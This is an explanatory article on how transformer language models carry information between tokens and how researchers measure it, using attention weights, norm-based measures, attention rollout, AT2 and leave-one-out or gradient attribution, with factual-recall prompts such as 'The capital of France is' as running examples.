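# Token-to-token dependencies in small open-weight language models, and what they show about factual recall

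## How a language model computes the next token from earlier ones

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. After "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of its probability on "Paris". The prompt does not contain that word, so the answer must come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. The prompt still determines which answer the model gives. Changing "France" to "Malaysia" should change the answer to "Kuala Lumpur", and changing "capital" to "currency" instead should change it to "the euro". A token-to-token dependency is an effect of an earlier token on the probability of a later one.

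Researchers trace these dependencies inside the model because the output alone doesn't show how the model produced it. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have first computed Texas and then the capital of Texas, or its weights may simply link Dallas with Austin, two names that appear together in many texts. Researchers can tell which happened only by examining the computation between prompt and answer, which in most current language models follows a design called the transformer.

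### Tokens, positions and vectors

The model first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, took apart, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Common words usually get a token each, while rarer names fall into pieces: the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". "The capital of France is" makes five tokens, at positions 1 to 5. (Many models put a start-of-text marker in front, which shifts every number by one.)

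The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table. It keeps one vector per position and updates it at every layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a mid-sized model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Given five tokens, Gaperon computes 160 updated vectors, or about 655,000 numbers, before it outputs any of its answer.

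### What one layer does to a vector

A layer adds two things to each vector. Write $x_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. In the notation of Geva and colleagues,

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Each layer $\ell$ updates the vector at token position $i$ by adding an attention output $a_i^{\ell}$ and the output $m_i^{\ell}$ of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network inside the layer. This description omits layer normalization, a rescaling step. Papers often call the running sum the residual stream.

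The attention output is itself a sum, over several attention heads that work in parallel. At position $i$, a head computes a score for each position $j$ that it may use. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head then takes a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps for one head as

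$$\alpha_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. The vectors $x$ come from the layer below. The learned matrix $W_{QK}$ determines how much weight each position gets. The learned matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information is taken from each vector and in what form it is added to the current one. A plot of attention weights therefore shows the effect of $W_{QK}$ but not of $W_{OV}$.

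The MLP transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. In most transformers, the layer adds the attention output to the vector before applying the MLP. GPT-J instead computes the attention and MLP outputs in parallel from the layer's input vector, and the update rule still holds.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealized example using the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLPs there combine the two names into one person and add associations stored in the weights, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Another head carries this information to the position of "plays", where the model predicts "basketball". Real models are messier, but the example follows the standard division of labour, in which attention heads move information between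 positions and MLPs process it within each position.

The analysis of token-to-token dependencies starts with attention because, in a standard transformer, only attention can carry information from one position to another. In the prompt "The capital of France is", "France" can affect the prediction at "is" only if attention carries information from position 4 to position 5. That information may also include content from earlier tokens. A head in an early layer may bring information about "capital" to the position of "France", and a head in a later layer may carry it from there to "is". By the middle layers, the vector at "France" holds more than the word itself, and a head that attends to that position picks up the information accumulated there.

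### From the last vector to a word

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at each position by one more matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities. For example, if a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 6 for "Paris", 3 for "Lyon" and 2 for "a", their probabilities would be 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

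The program around the model then picks a token, usually either the most probable one or a random draw according to the probabilities, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes the step. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Long answers come out of this loop one token at a time. In the terms of probability theory, the model gives a text of $n$ tokens the probability

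$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = P(t_1)\, P(t_2 \mid t_1) \cdots P(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

A factual answer can span several tokens, as "Kuala Lumpur" usually does. The model predicts the first token from the prompt alone, and each later token from the prompt plus the part of the answer it has already written, called the generated prefix. Once the model has written "Kuala", it can easily guess "Lumpur" without any knowledge of Malaysia. Many experiments look only at the first token for this reason. Geva and colleagues, for example, state that they treat "Wash" as the answer when a model predicts it as the start of "Washington".

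### Which attention row belongs to which prediction

Each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, a restriction called causal masking. The model enforces it by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. For five tokens, one head's nonzero weights therefore form a triangle, with one weight in the row for position 1, two in the row for position 2, and so on up to five in the row for position 5 ("is"), fifteen in all.

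At every position, the model predicts the token that comes next, even where the prompt already supplies it. People who are new to attention maps often match positions to the wrong predicted tokens.

| Position | Token at this position | Positions it can attend to | Next token, which this row helps to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 1 | capital |
| 2 | capital | 1–2 | of |
| 3 | of | 1–3 | France |
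| 4 | France | 1–4 | is |
| 5 | is | 1–5 | Paris |
| 6 | Paris | 1–6 | whatever follows, perhaps a full stop |

The attention row at position $i$ is part of the computation that predicts token $i+1$. For the prediction of "Paris", the row to read is therefore the one at "is". The model computes the row at "Paris" only in the next round of the loop, once "Paris" has become an input, and uses it to predict the full stop. An attention map of the finished sentence still contains the right row, one line above the row labelled "Paris", because causal masking keeps the rows for positions 1 to 5 unchanged when "Paris" is added to the end.

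The answer position is the last one before the answer, where the model predicts the answer's first token. Here it is the position of "is", the only one in the prompt from which a head can attend to all five tokens. The rows above the one for "is" show where the vectors at "France" and elsewhere may have picked up their content before a head at "is" used them.

### Facts as subject, relation and attribute

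Researchers who study factual recall divide a fact into three parts. The subject is what the fact is about (France), the relation is the kind of fact (has the capital), and the attribute is the value that completes it (Paris). A prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the attribute. Geva and colleagues use "Beats Music is owned by", with "Apple" as the attribute, and they count every token outside the subject as part of the relation. In the running example, "The capital of" and "is" therefore both belong to the relation, and the answer position is a relation token. The rule is coarse, since "capital" carries more information about the relation than "The" does, but it applies to every prompt in the same way.

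The model could have produced "Austin" by retrieval or by composition. Retrieval means answering from a stored link between this subject, this relation and this attribute. Composition means first computing an intermediate value, here Texas, and then using it to compute the answer. Both working definitions will need to be more precise, partly because even plain retrieval involves some combining. In Beckmann's example, the model has to put "Michael" and "Jordan" together before it can recall anything about the man.

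### Why the evidence comes from small open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware (HotHardware, *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs*). Researchers can therefore read every intermediate vector, replace one with another, or stop an attention head from attending to "France", then rerun the prompt to see what changes. A model offered only as an online service returns only text and perhaps a few probabilities.

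The hardware needed to run a model depends on the model's size. A model with 30 billion parameters, or weights, typically requires over 55 gigabytes of memory before any compression, according to *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (The Indian Express, 2026). At the same rate, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 gigabytes and one with 1 billion takes about 2, so either fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card with room left for the intermediate vectors. Models in this range can still answer simple questions about capitals, which makes them a reasonable compromise between size and ability. Whether a mechanism found in them also operates in a model a hundred times larger has to be tested separately.

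Several families offered models of this size in late 2026. Alibaba's Qwen is the most used open family overall, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open-model adoption, and its 3.5 generation starts below 1 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 4 includes an "Effective 2B" and an "Effective 4B" model. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters. The research institute Ai2 offers Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters and, since 30 November 2026, a suite of five models from 275 million to 2.7 billion. *Introducing Olmicro* presents the suite as material for research on modest hardware. Ai2 also publishes the suite's training data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can also study when in training an ability appeared. Other recent open releases are too large for this purpose. Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which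 Lacombe and Martins (2026) describe as a laptop model in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, is just outside the range.

In some new models, recurrent layers also move information between tokens by passing a running summary of the text from each position to the next. Ai2 (2026) released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that mixes these layers with attention. In the Olmicro models, 80% of the layers are recurrent. Information about "France" can reach "is" through any of those layers without appearing in the attention weights, and an attention map covers only the remaining fifth of the layers. The classic experiments mostly used older models with attention in every layer, such as GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, so anyone repeating them on a current model should first check its layer types.

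In models of that kind, three questions about a token such as "France" are easy to confuse. The first is how much attention weight a head gave to the position of "France" from the position of "is". The second is what the head passed on between those positions. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the weights alone ignore the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight can deliver very little, as is often the case for the first position in a text (known as an attention sink). *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) goes further and splits an attention block's effect on the logit of a predicted token, such as "Paris", into a share for each input token. The third question is whether the prediction depended on what passed between the two positions. To answer it, one has to remove the token or block the connection, run the model again, and see whether "Paris"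 becomes less likely.

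## What an attention weight measures and what it leaves out

At the position of "is" in "The capital of France is", every attention head assigns some share of its weight to "France". Attention maps show this share. It is also the easiest internal quantity to obtain, so attempts to trace token-to-token dependencies tend to start with it. How much it can explain about the prediction of "Paris" depends on how the head computes it and how the model then uses it.

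### From queries and keys to a weight

A head multiplies the vector at the current position $i$ by a learned matrix $W_Q$, which gives a query, $q_i = x_i W_Q$. It multiplies the vector at each position $j$ by another matrix, $W_K$, which gives a key, $k_j = x_j W_K$. The score for the pair is the dot product of query and key, scaled and masked, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i k_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + m_{i,j}, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{r} e^{s_{i,r}}}$$

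The term $m_{i,j}$ is the causal mask, which is 0 for positions that $i$ can attend to and minus infinity for the rest. The matrix $W_{QK}$ in the shorter formula above is $W_Q W_K^{\top}$. Most current models also rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score reflects distance as well as content.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps the scores small enough for softmax to spread weight across several positions. With heads of size 128, a common choice, the divisor is about 11.3. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the same scores would be 22.6, 11.3 and 0, and the first position would get 99.999% of the weight.

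For the head's output, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use a form that separates the weight from what it multiplies. Leaving out the bias terms, it is

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = x W_V W_O$$

Here $xW_V$ is the value vector, and $W_O$ converts it back to the size of the model's main vectors. Together, $W_V$ and $W_O$ make up the earlier $W_{OV}$. The result $f(x_j)$, the transformed value vector, is position $j$'s contribution to this head's output before the attention weight is applied.

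### Getting the weights out of a model

Attention weights are easy to extract for a short prompt. In Hugging Face's transformers library, a user loads the model with the plain ("eager") attention code and requests the attention maps along with the output. Llama-3.1-8B produces 1,024 maps, one for each of the 32 heads in its 32 layers. For a five-token prompt ending in "is", these maps contain 15,360 nonzero weights, of which 5,120 are in the rows for "is".

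Long prompts need far more memory, because the size of a map grows with the square of the number of tokens. At 10,000 tokens, the 1,024 maps would fill about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Fast attention code such as FlashAttention computes the weights as it needs them and never stores the whole map, so it often has no weights to return. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) recomputes the weights it needs from the vectors that the model saved at each layer. For the answer position alone, this takes one query per head and the keys of the earlier positions, so the amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the prompt.

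A thousand attention maps are too many to inspect, so researchers usually average them over heads, or over heads and layers. This can hide the head they are looking for. If one head in a layer of 32 gives "France" a weight of 0.90 and the other 31 give it 0.02 each, the average is only 0.0475, and "France" appears to receive little attention in that layer. Averaging also assumes that all heads matter equally for the prediction.

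*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes write a word that their instruction forbids. It compares attention, averaged over heads, at the point where the model either writes the word or avoids it. In the cases where the model had the strongest tendency to write the forbidden word, the words "Do not" received 0.006 of the attention both when the model obeyed and when it failed. The forbidden word itself received 0.011 in the failures and 0.012 in the successes. These averages don't show whether attention at that position is unrelated to the failures, or whether a few heads do differ and the averaging hides it.

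### Large weights that deliver little

In an invented example, an attention head at the position of "is" puts most of its weight on the first token, some on "France" and a little on "capital". The lengths of the transformed value vectors are also invented.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of $f(x)$ | Weighted length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (first token) | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 10% |
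| capital | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 13% |
| France | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 | 77% |

This head gives its largest weight to "The", but most of what it adds to the vector at "is" comes from "France". The last two columns show the norm-based measure of Kobayashi and colleagues, which multiplies each weight by the length (the norm) of the vector it applies to and compares the products $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$ instead of the weights.

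The first token in the table is an attention sink. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so even when nothing in a sentence is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, and putting it on a position with a tiny value vector has little effect on the head's output. In a model with causal masking, the first position is also convenient because every later position can attend to it.

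Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. BERT's input contains separator tokens that mark the ends of passages. Clark and colleagues had earlier shown that these separators receive very large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. They guessed that attending to a separator was a way of doing nothing. To check, Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and recorded the weights and vector lengths in all 144 heads. For separators, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. When the measure included vector lengths, the contribution of separators, full stops and commas was small rather than dominant.

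Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), while the weights had almost no relation to rarity (0.06). BERT's heads therefore seem to reduce the influence of common words like "the" mainly through the value vectors, which a map of weights does not show. The same study also used the norms to match German words to their English translations inside a translation model, a task with known right answers, and got more accurate matches than others had got from weights.

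The table, however, exaggerates how much vector lengths vary. Its longest vector is 40 times its shortest, while the ratio was about 13 in the BERT head with the most variable lengths. In a typical head, most lengths were within 22% of the average. For two ordinary words in the same head, comparing weights will often give the same order as comparing norms. Comparing weights is badly misleading mainly at the sinks, which in this experiment are BERT's separators. The first position in a small generative model acts similarly, but its numbers could well be different.

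Some people delete the first column of the map and rescale the rest, which hides whether a head was nearly idle. In the invented example, rescaling gives 0.75 to "France" and 0.25 to "capital". A head with weights of 0.99, 0.0075 and 0.0025 gives the same result, even though its original weight on "France" was only a twentieth as large.

*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a blog post, describes a toy model with the reverse problem, a small weight on the position that matters most. The model is given the address of a memory cell and has to read the bit stored there. Flipping that bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, and flipping the bit in any other cell changed it about 0.5% of the time, so the model was clearly reading the right cell. When the memory was large, though, the final position gave the right cell little of its attention for most addresses. Activation patching,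 which swaps internal vectors between two runs, revealed the bit's route through the network. This is one person's experiment on a very small network, but the arithmetic behind it applies to any transformer, particularly when the computation is spread across several heads and layers.

Norms are also incomplete, because they measure a vector's length but not its direction. If the contributions of "France" and "capital" pointed in opposite directions, their sum would have length 0.50, even though their separate lengths add up to 0.70. A long vector may also raise the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon" equally, leaving the difference between them unchanged. Detecting this requires splitting the head's effect on the logits by source token.

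### Attention rollout: following the weights through the layers

The vector at "France" picks up content from other tokens as it passes through the layers, so a weight on that position in an upper layer doesn't measure attention to the word alone. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes a simple correction called attention rollout, which multiplies the weights across layers to trace them back to the input tokens.

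Rollout first averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $W$. Since a layer adds its attention output to the vector already there, rollout counts half of each new vector as coming from attention and half as coming from the old vector at the same position:

$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the old vector. Entry $(i,j)$ of $R$ is the sum of the values of all paths from input token $j$ to position $i$, where a path's value is the product of the weights along it.

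Three tokens and two layers are enough to see what this does. Keep only "capital", "France" and "is" from the running example, in that order, and let the first layer have the weights

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer only the row for "is" matters. Let it be 0.1 for "capital", 0.8 for "France" and 0.1 for "is" itself. Mixing in the old vector turns this into 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. Multiplying by $A_1$ gives

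- capital: 0.05 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.225
- France: 0.40 × 0.7 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.335
- is: 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44

In the second layer, the raw attention weight on "France" is eight times the weight on "capital". After rollout, the ratio is about three to two. More than half of the rollout score for "capital" (0.12 of 0.225) comes through the position of "France", which received content from "capital" in the first layer.

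To test the method, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a blank, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared those changes with the attention scores. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with the measured changes was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. It was 0.70 for attention flow, a variant that treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could pass from a token to the output. All the methods did poorly on a sentiment model based on a smaller version of BERT, where they were compared with gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each token would alter the output. The correlation there was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout, so rollout's large improvement on the verb task may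 not carry over to other tasks or models.

Neither of these models used causal masking, which Abnar and Zuidema warn biases rollout toward early tokens. For example, suppose each position in a three-token model divides its attention equally among the positions it can attend to. After two layers of rollout from the last position, the first token scores 0.32 and the second 0.24, even though the last position attends equally to both in each layer. The scores differ only because the second position can attend to the first but not vice versa. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions available to each row before applying rollout to a model like GPT-2. A sink at the first position makes the bias worse.

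The multiplication also leaves out most of what a transformer does besides attending. Rollout ignores the value vectors, so an attention sink with a near-zero value vector counts in full. It also ignores the MLPs. If an MLP at "France" adds information about Paris to the vector there, rollout still treats that vector as a mixture of input tokens in fixed proportions. Rollout scores are never negative, so a head that lowers the logit of "Paris" adds as much to a token's score as a head that raises it. The half-and-half split is a convention, and attention may contribute far less than half in one layer and more in another. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which builds on the method, uses "influence" to mean what the rollout matrix encodes, not how the hidden vectors actually evolve.

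Rollout has a more basic limitation for factual recall, because it doesn't use the predicted probabilities. Its scores from the position of "is" are the same whether we want to explain "Paris" or "Lyon". *AtMan* (2023) tried to get around this in generative models by appending the answer to the prompt and running rollout from the answer's tokens. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, rollout found the relevant text with an average precision of 23.1. AtMan's own method, which turns down the attention to each token and measures the change in the prediction, reached 73.7. *AtMan* was testing its own method, so the comparison should be discounted somewhat, but the gap is wide. Its version of rollout also used rows that come after the prediction it was supposed to explain.

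### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about whether attention explains predictions before most of them worked on transformers. The main experiments, from 2019, used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a vector for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of those vectors, and the network classified the text from that average. The results don't carry over directly to a model with a thousand heads, but part of the argument still applies.

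Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and substantially different weights should produce a different prediction.

To test the first condition, they compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted, and found modest agreement. The rank correlation with gradients (where 1 is perfect agreement) was about 0.37 on film reviews from IMDb and about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both sets. This suggests that agreement was lower in the recurrent network because it mixes information across words. The vector at a word may hold information from anywhere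 in the text, so the weight on that vector is weak evidence about that word. Vectors in the middle layers of a transformer are mixed similarly.

For the second condition, they kept the trained network fixed and replaced its attention weights. First they shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and they often found very different ones. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. One exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few telling words decided the positive cases and moving the weights away from them did change the answer.

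These substitutions show that the prediction did not depend on that exact pattern of weights, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer might never have produced the substitute weights, and that a prediction can have more than one adequate explanation. They also caution against treating gradients as a definitive measure of a token's importance.

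Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, took up the first of those concessions. They argued that the network learned its weights together with everything else, and that someone who detaches the weights and picks new ones separately for each text has enormous freedom. A review has 179 words on average, and the output is a single number between 0 and 1, which means that many different weightings of the 179 vectors will give the same output.

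They also tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. Giving every word equal weight barely lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for classifying news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960, so scrambling the weights on that task could prove nothing. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They retrained the network from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway, and the weights varied a good deal for patients without diabetes.

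Their fairer version of the attack was to train a whole second network that imitates the first one's predictions while moving its attention away. It minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

where the first term is the distance between the two networks' predictions, the second is the divergence between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Such networks exist. On IMDb one matched the original's accuracy with attention weights at a divergence of 0.405, where the maximum possible is 0.693. That is less extreme than what Jain and Wallace found by hand, but it is still a real alternative.

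The most interesting test came next. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a simple network that sees every word in isolation, and asked how well it could classify with the weights as a guide. On IMDb it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. The original weights had picked out words that were informative on their own. The imitator's weights were worse than none. (On one of the four datasets, about anaemia, the two sets of weights did equally well.)

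Neither side won outright, partly because they wanted different things from an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. They accept that anyone hoping to get "one true, faithful interpretation" from the weights should hesitate. They also find the evidence convincing that attention weights correlate only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out results. These weak correlations matter more for tracing dependencies than the substitute weights do, because the question there is whether a large weight goes with a large effect.

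Later work made the imitation test look less decisive, whether or not it finds different weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that a network forced to repeat another's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to pick up the same patterns in the data, which limits how far its attention can move. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it failed to produce different weights. Perhaps weights are easy to replace mainly when the output is a yes or a no. There may be less room to change them when a model has to choose "Paris" from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but none of these papers tested that.

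Researchers still interpret attention weights, including those of small models. In *Entity Tracking in Small Language Models*, Jeon and Strube (2025) report that names and other entities consistently receive a lot of attention, and that fine-tuning increased both this attention and accuracy on entity-related tasks. These results make attention a convenient diagnostic, but they don't establish whether the increased attention caused the gain in accuracy.

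### Learning how far to trust each head

AT2 (Attribution with Attention) measures which attention heads are informative. Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They count a piece of text as having influenced an answer if removing the text makes the answer less probable.

AT2 gives every head one coefficient, $\theta_{\ell,h}$, and scores a piece of text $s$ by

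$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell,h}\; \bar{\alpha}_{\ell,h}(s)$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_{\ell,h}(s)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. With all coefficients equal, this is plain averaging, and training starts from there. For each of 2,000 training examples, the procedure blocks a random half of the context tokens, 32 times over, and records the probability of the answer each time. It then adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores of the tokens left in place correlate as well as possible with those probabilities. The total cost is about 64,000 runs of the model, paid once. For Llama-3.1-8B it yields 1,024 coefficients, which then apply to any new prompt.

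In one example, Phi-3.5-mini processes a report of an American football game and outputs that Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was 21 yards. A head in layer 19 attends to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while a head in layer 6 attends to apparently unrelated words. Averaging attention over all heads gives the highest score to a token with no visible connection to the question, but AT2 identifies the relevant tokens.

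The larger test covered news summaries, questions about supplied documents, and the reasoning model's own intermediate text, with 400 examples per dataset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the five highest-scoring pieces and measured how much the answer's log-probability fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 beat plain averaging and gradients on both measures. It did about as well as a method that fits a new model to each answer, which takes at least 32 extra runs. AT2 needs no extra runs, and even when it has to recompute the attention weights, doing so takes less than half the time of a single run. Coefficients trained on a generic set of instructions worked nearly as well as coefficients trained on the task itself.

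Plain averaging failed badly on Phi-3.5-mini, though earlier work by some of the same researchers had found it effective for some models and very inaccurate for others. The useful heads were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were spread more evenly through the other two models, so a rule such as "average the middle layers" would suit one model but not another.

AT2 is connected to the 2019 dispute by its use of removal as the standard. The method in *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also learns from the weights of separate heads, but it trains on words that annotators, including another language model, marked as justifying a label. It agrees with human markings better than 13 other methods do. This agreement is plausibility in Wiegreffe and Pinter's sense, and a method can score well on it by highlighting the words a person would have used, even if the model used different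 ones.

AT2 adds up separate scores, so it can't represent interactions between tokens. In "The capital of France is", for example, it can't represent "capital" mattering only when "France" is there too. It also multiplies all of a head's weights by the same coefficient. In the invented head with 0.80 on the first token and 0.15 on "France", no positive coefficient can put "France" ahead, so the scores from other heads have to do that. Finally, attention contributes to the whole predicted distribution. If a model gives one word a probability of 0.5 and another 0.4, Cohen-Wang and colleagues note, its heads probably attend to tokens that matter for both, and the weights don't show which tokens matter for which word.

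Their tests also concern text that was in the prompt. A head that copies "21" from a match report gets a high coefficient, but "Paris" is not in the prompt, so the model has to produce it from its weights. It is an open question whether the coefficients suit answers of that kind. There is little reason to rely on them for a prompt this short anyway, because removing each of its five tokens in turn takes only five runs.

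## Scoring the influence of each earlier token on one prediction

Anyone who can run a model can test a token's influence by removing it from the prompt and seeing how the answer changes, without examining attention heads. The model can be treated as a function $F$ that takes the input tokens and returns one number, such as the log-probability of "Paris". An influence score measures how much one token contributed to that number. The score means little unless the method is named with it, because different methods give different scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

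### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one token, reruns the model and takes the difference:

$$\text{score}_i = F(x) - F(x_{\neg i})$$

Here $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$. In an invented example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is". Replacing "France" with a neutral filler lowers the probability to 0.02, and replacing "capital" lowers it to 0.30. The log-probability falls by $\log(0.90/0.02) \approx 3.8$ for "France" and by $\log(0.90/0.30) \approx 1.1$ for "capital". The falls in plain probability are much closer, at 0.88 and 0.60. Log-probability reflects the ratios, since replacing "France" makes "Paris" 45 times less likely and replacing "capital" makes it only 3 times less likely.

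A negative score means "Paris" became more likely without the token. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), an early source for the method, uses negative scores in error analysis to find words the model was wrong to rely on.

Leave-one-out scoring can miss the influence of two tokens when either one is enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a model given the prompt "France is in Europe. The capital of France is" needs only one of the two mentions of France to produce "Paris". Replacing either mention alone leaves the probability of "Paris" at 0.90, but replacing both lowers it to 0.02. Both mentions get a score of zero, so a reader of the scores would conclude that neither affected the answer.

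The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, fixes this by adding the tokens back one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. Whichever mention is added back first adds 3.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1.9. But an exact calculation needs one run of the model for every subset of the tokens, which is 32 runs for a five-token prompt and over a million for twenty tokens.

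### Deleting, masking and swapping are different tests

There are several ways to remove a token, and they can give different scores. Deleting "France" from "The capital of France is" leaves "The capital of is". This is ungrammatical, and "is" has moved from position 5 to position 4, so "Paris" may become less likely for reasons that have little to do with France.

Masking replaces the vector for "France" with a placeholder, usually a vector of zeros or the average of many token vectors, and keeps every other token in its position. Such a vector may never have occurred in training, so nobody can predict how the model will respond.

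Replacing "France" with "Malaysia" gives a normal sentence, but the new word is evidence for another answer. The probability of "Paris" might fall to 0.0001, a drop of 9.1 in log-probability, and part of that drop comes from adding "Malaysia" rather than removing "France". Replacing "France" with "Gaul" might change the probability very little. A swap therefore measures the difference between "France" and one substitute. This is often the comparison a researcher wants, provided they report the substitute with the score.

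Sarpong and Commey treat the meaning of "absent" as one of five choices hidden in attribution methods, and argue that every method makes such assumptions. I think the choice matters more for the short factual prompts here, where a single odd token is a fifth of the input, than it would for a long review.

### Gradient times input

Long prompts make one rerun per token expensive. Gradients give an estimate for all tokens at once. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, the vector that the model looks up before its first layer. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} F$ holds the rate at which the output changes with each number in that vector, and gradient times input multiplies the two:

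$$\text{score}_i = \nabla_{x_i} F(x) \cdot x_i$$

If $F$ were linear, this would equal the change from setting $x_i$ to zero, so the method is a linear estimate of the masking test. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed it at 0.63 seconds per film review on Llama-3.1-8B. Value zeroing, which blanks the token representations in turn and reruns the model, took 45.2 seconds.

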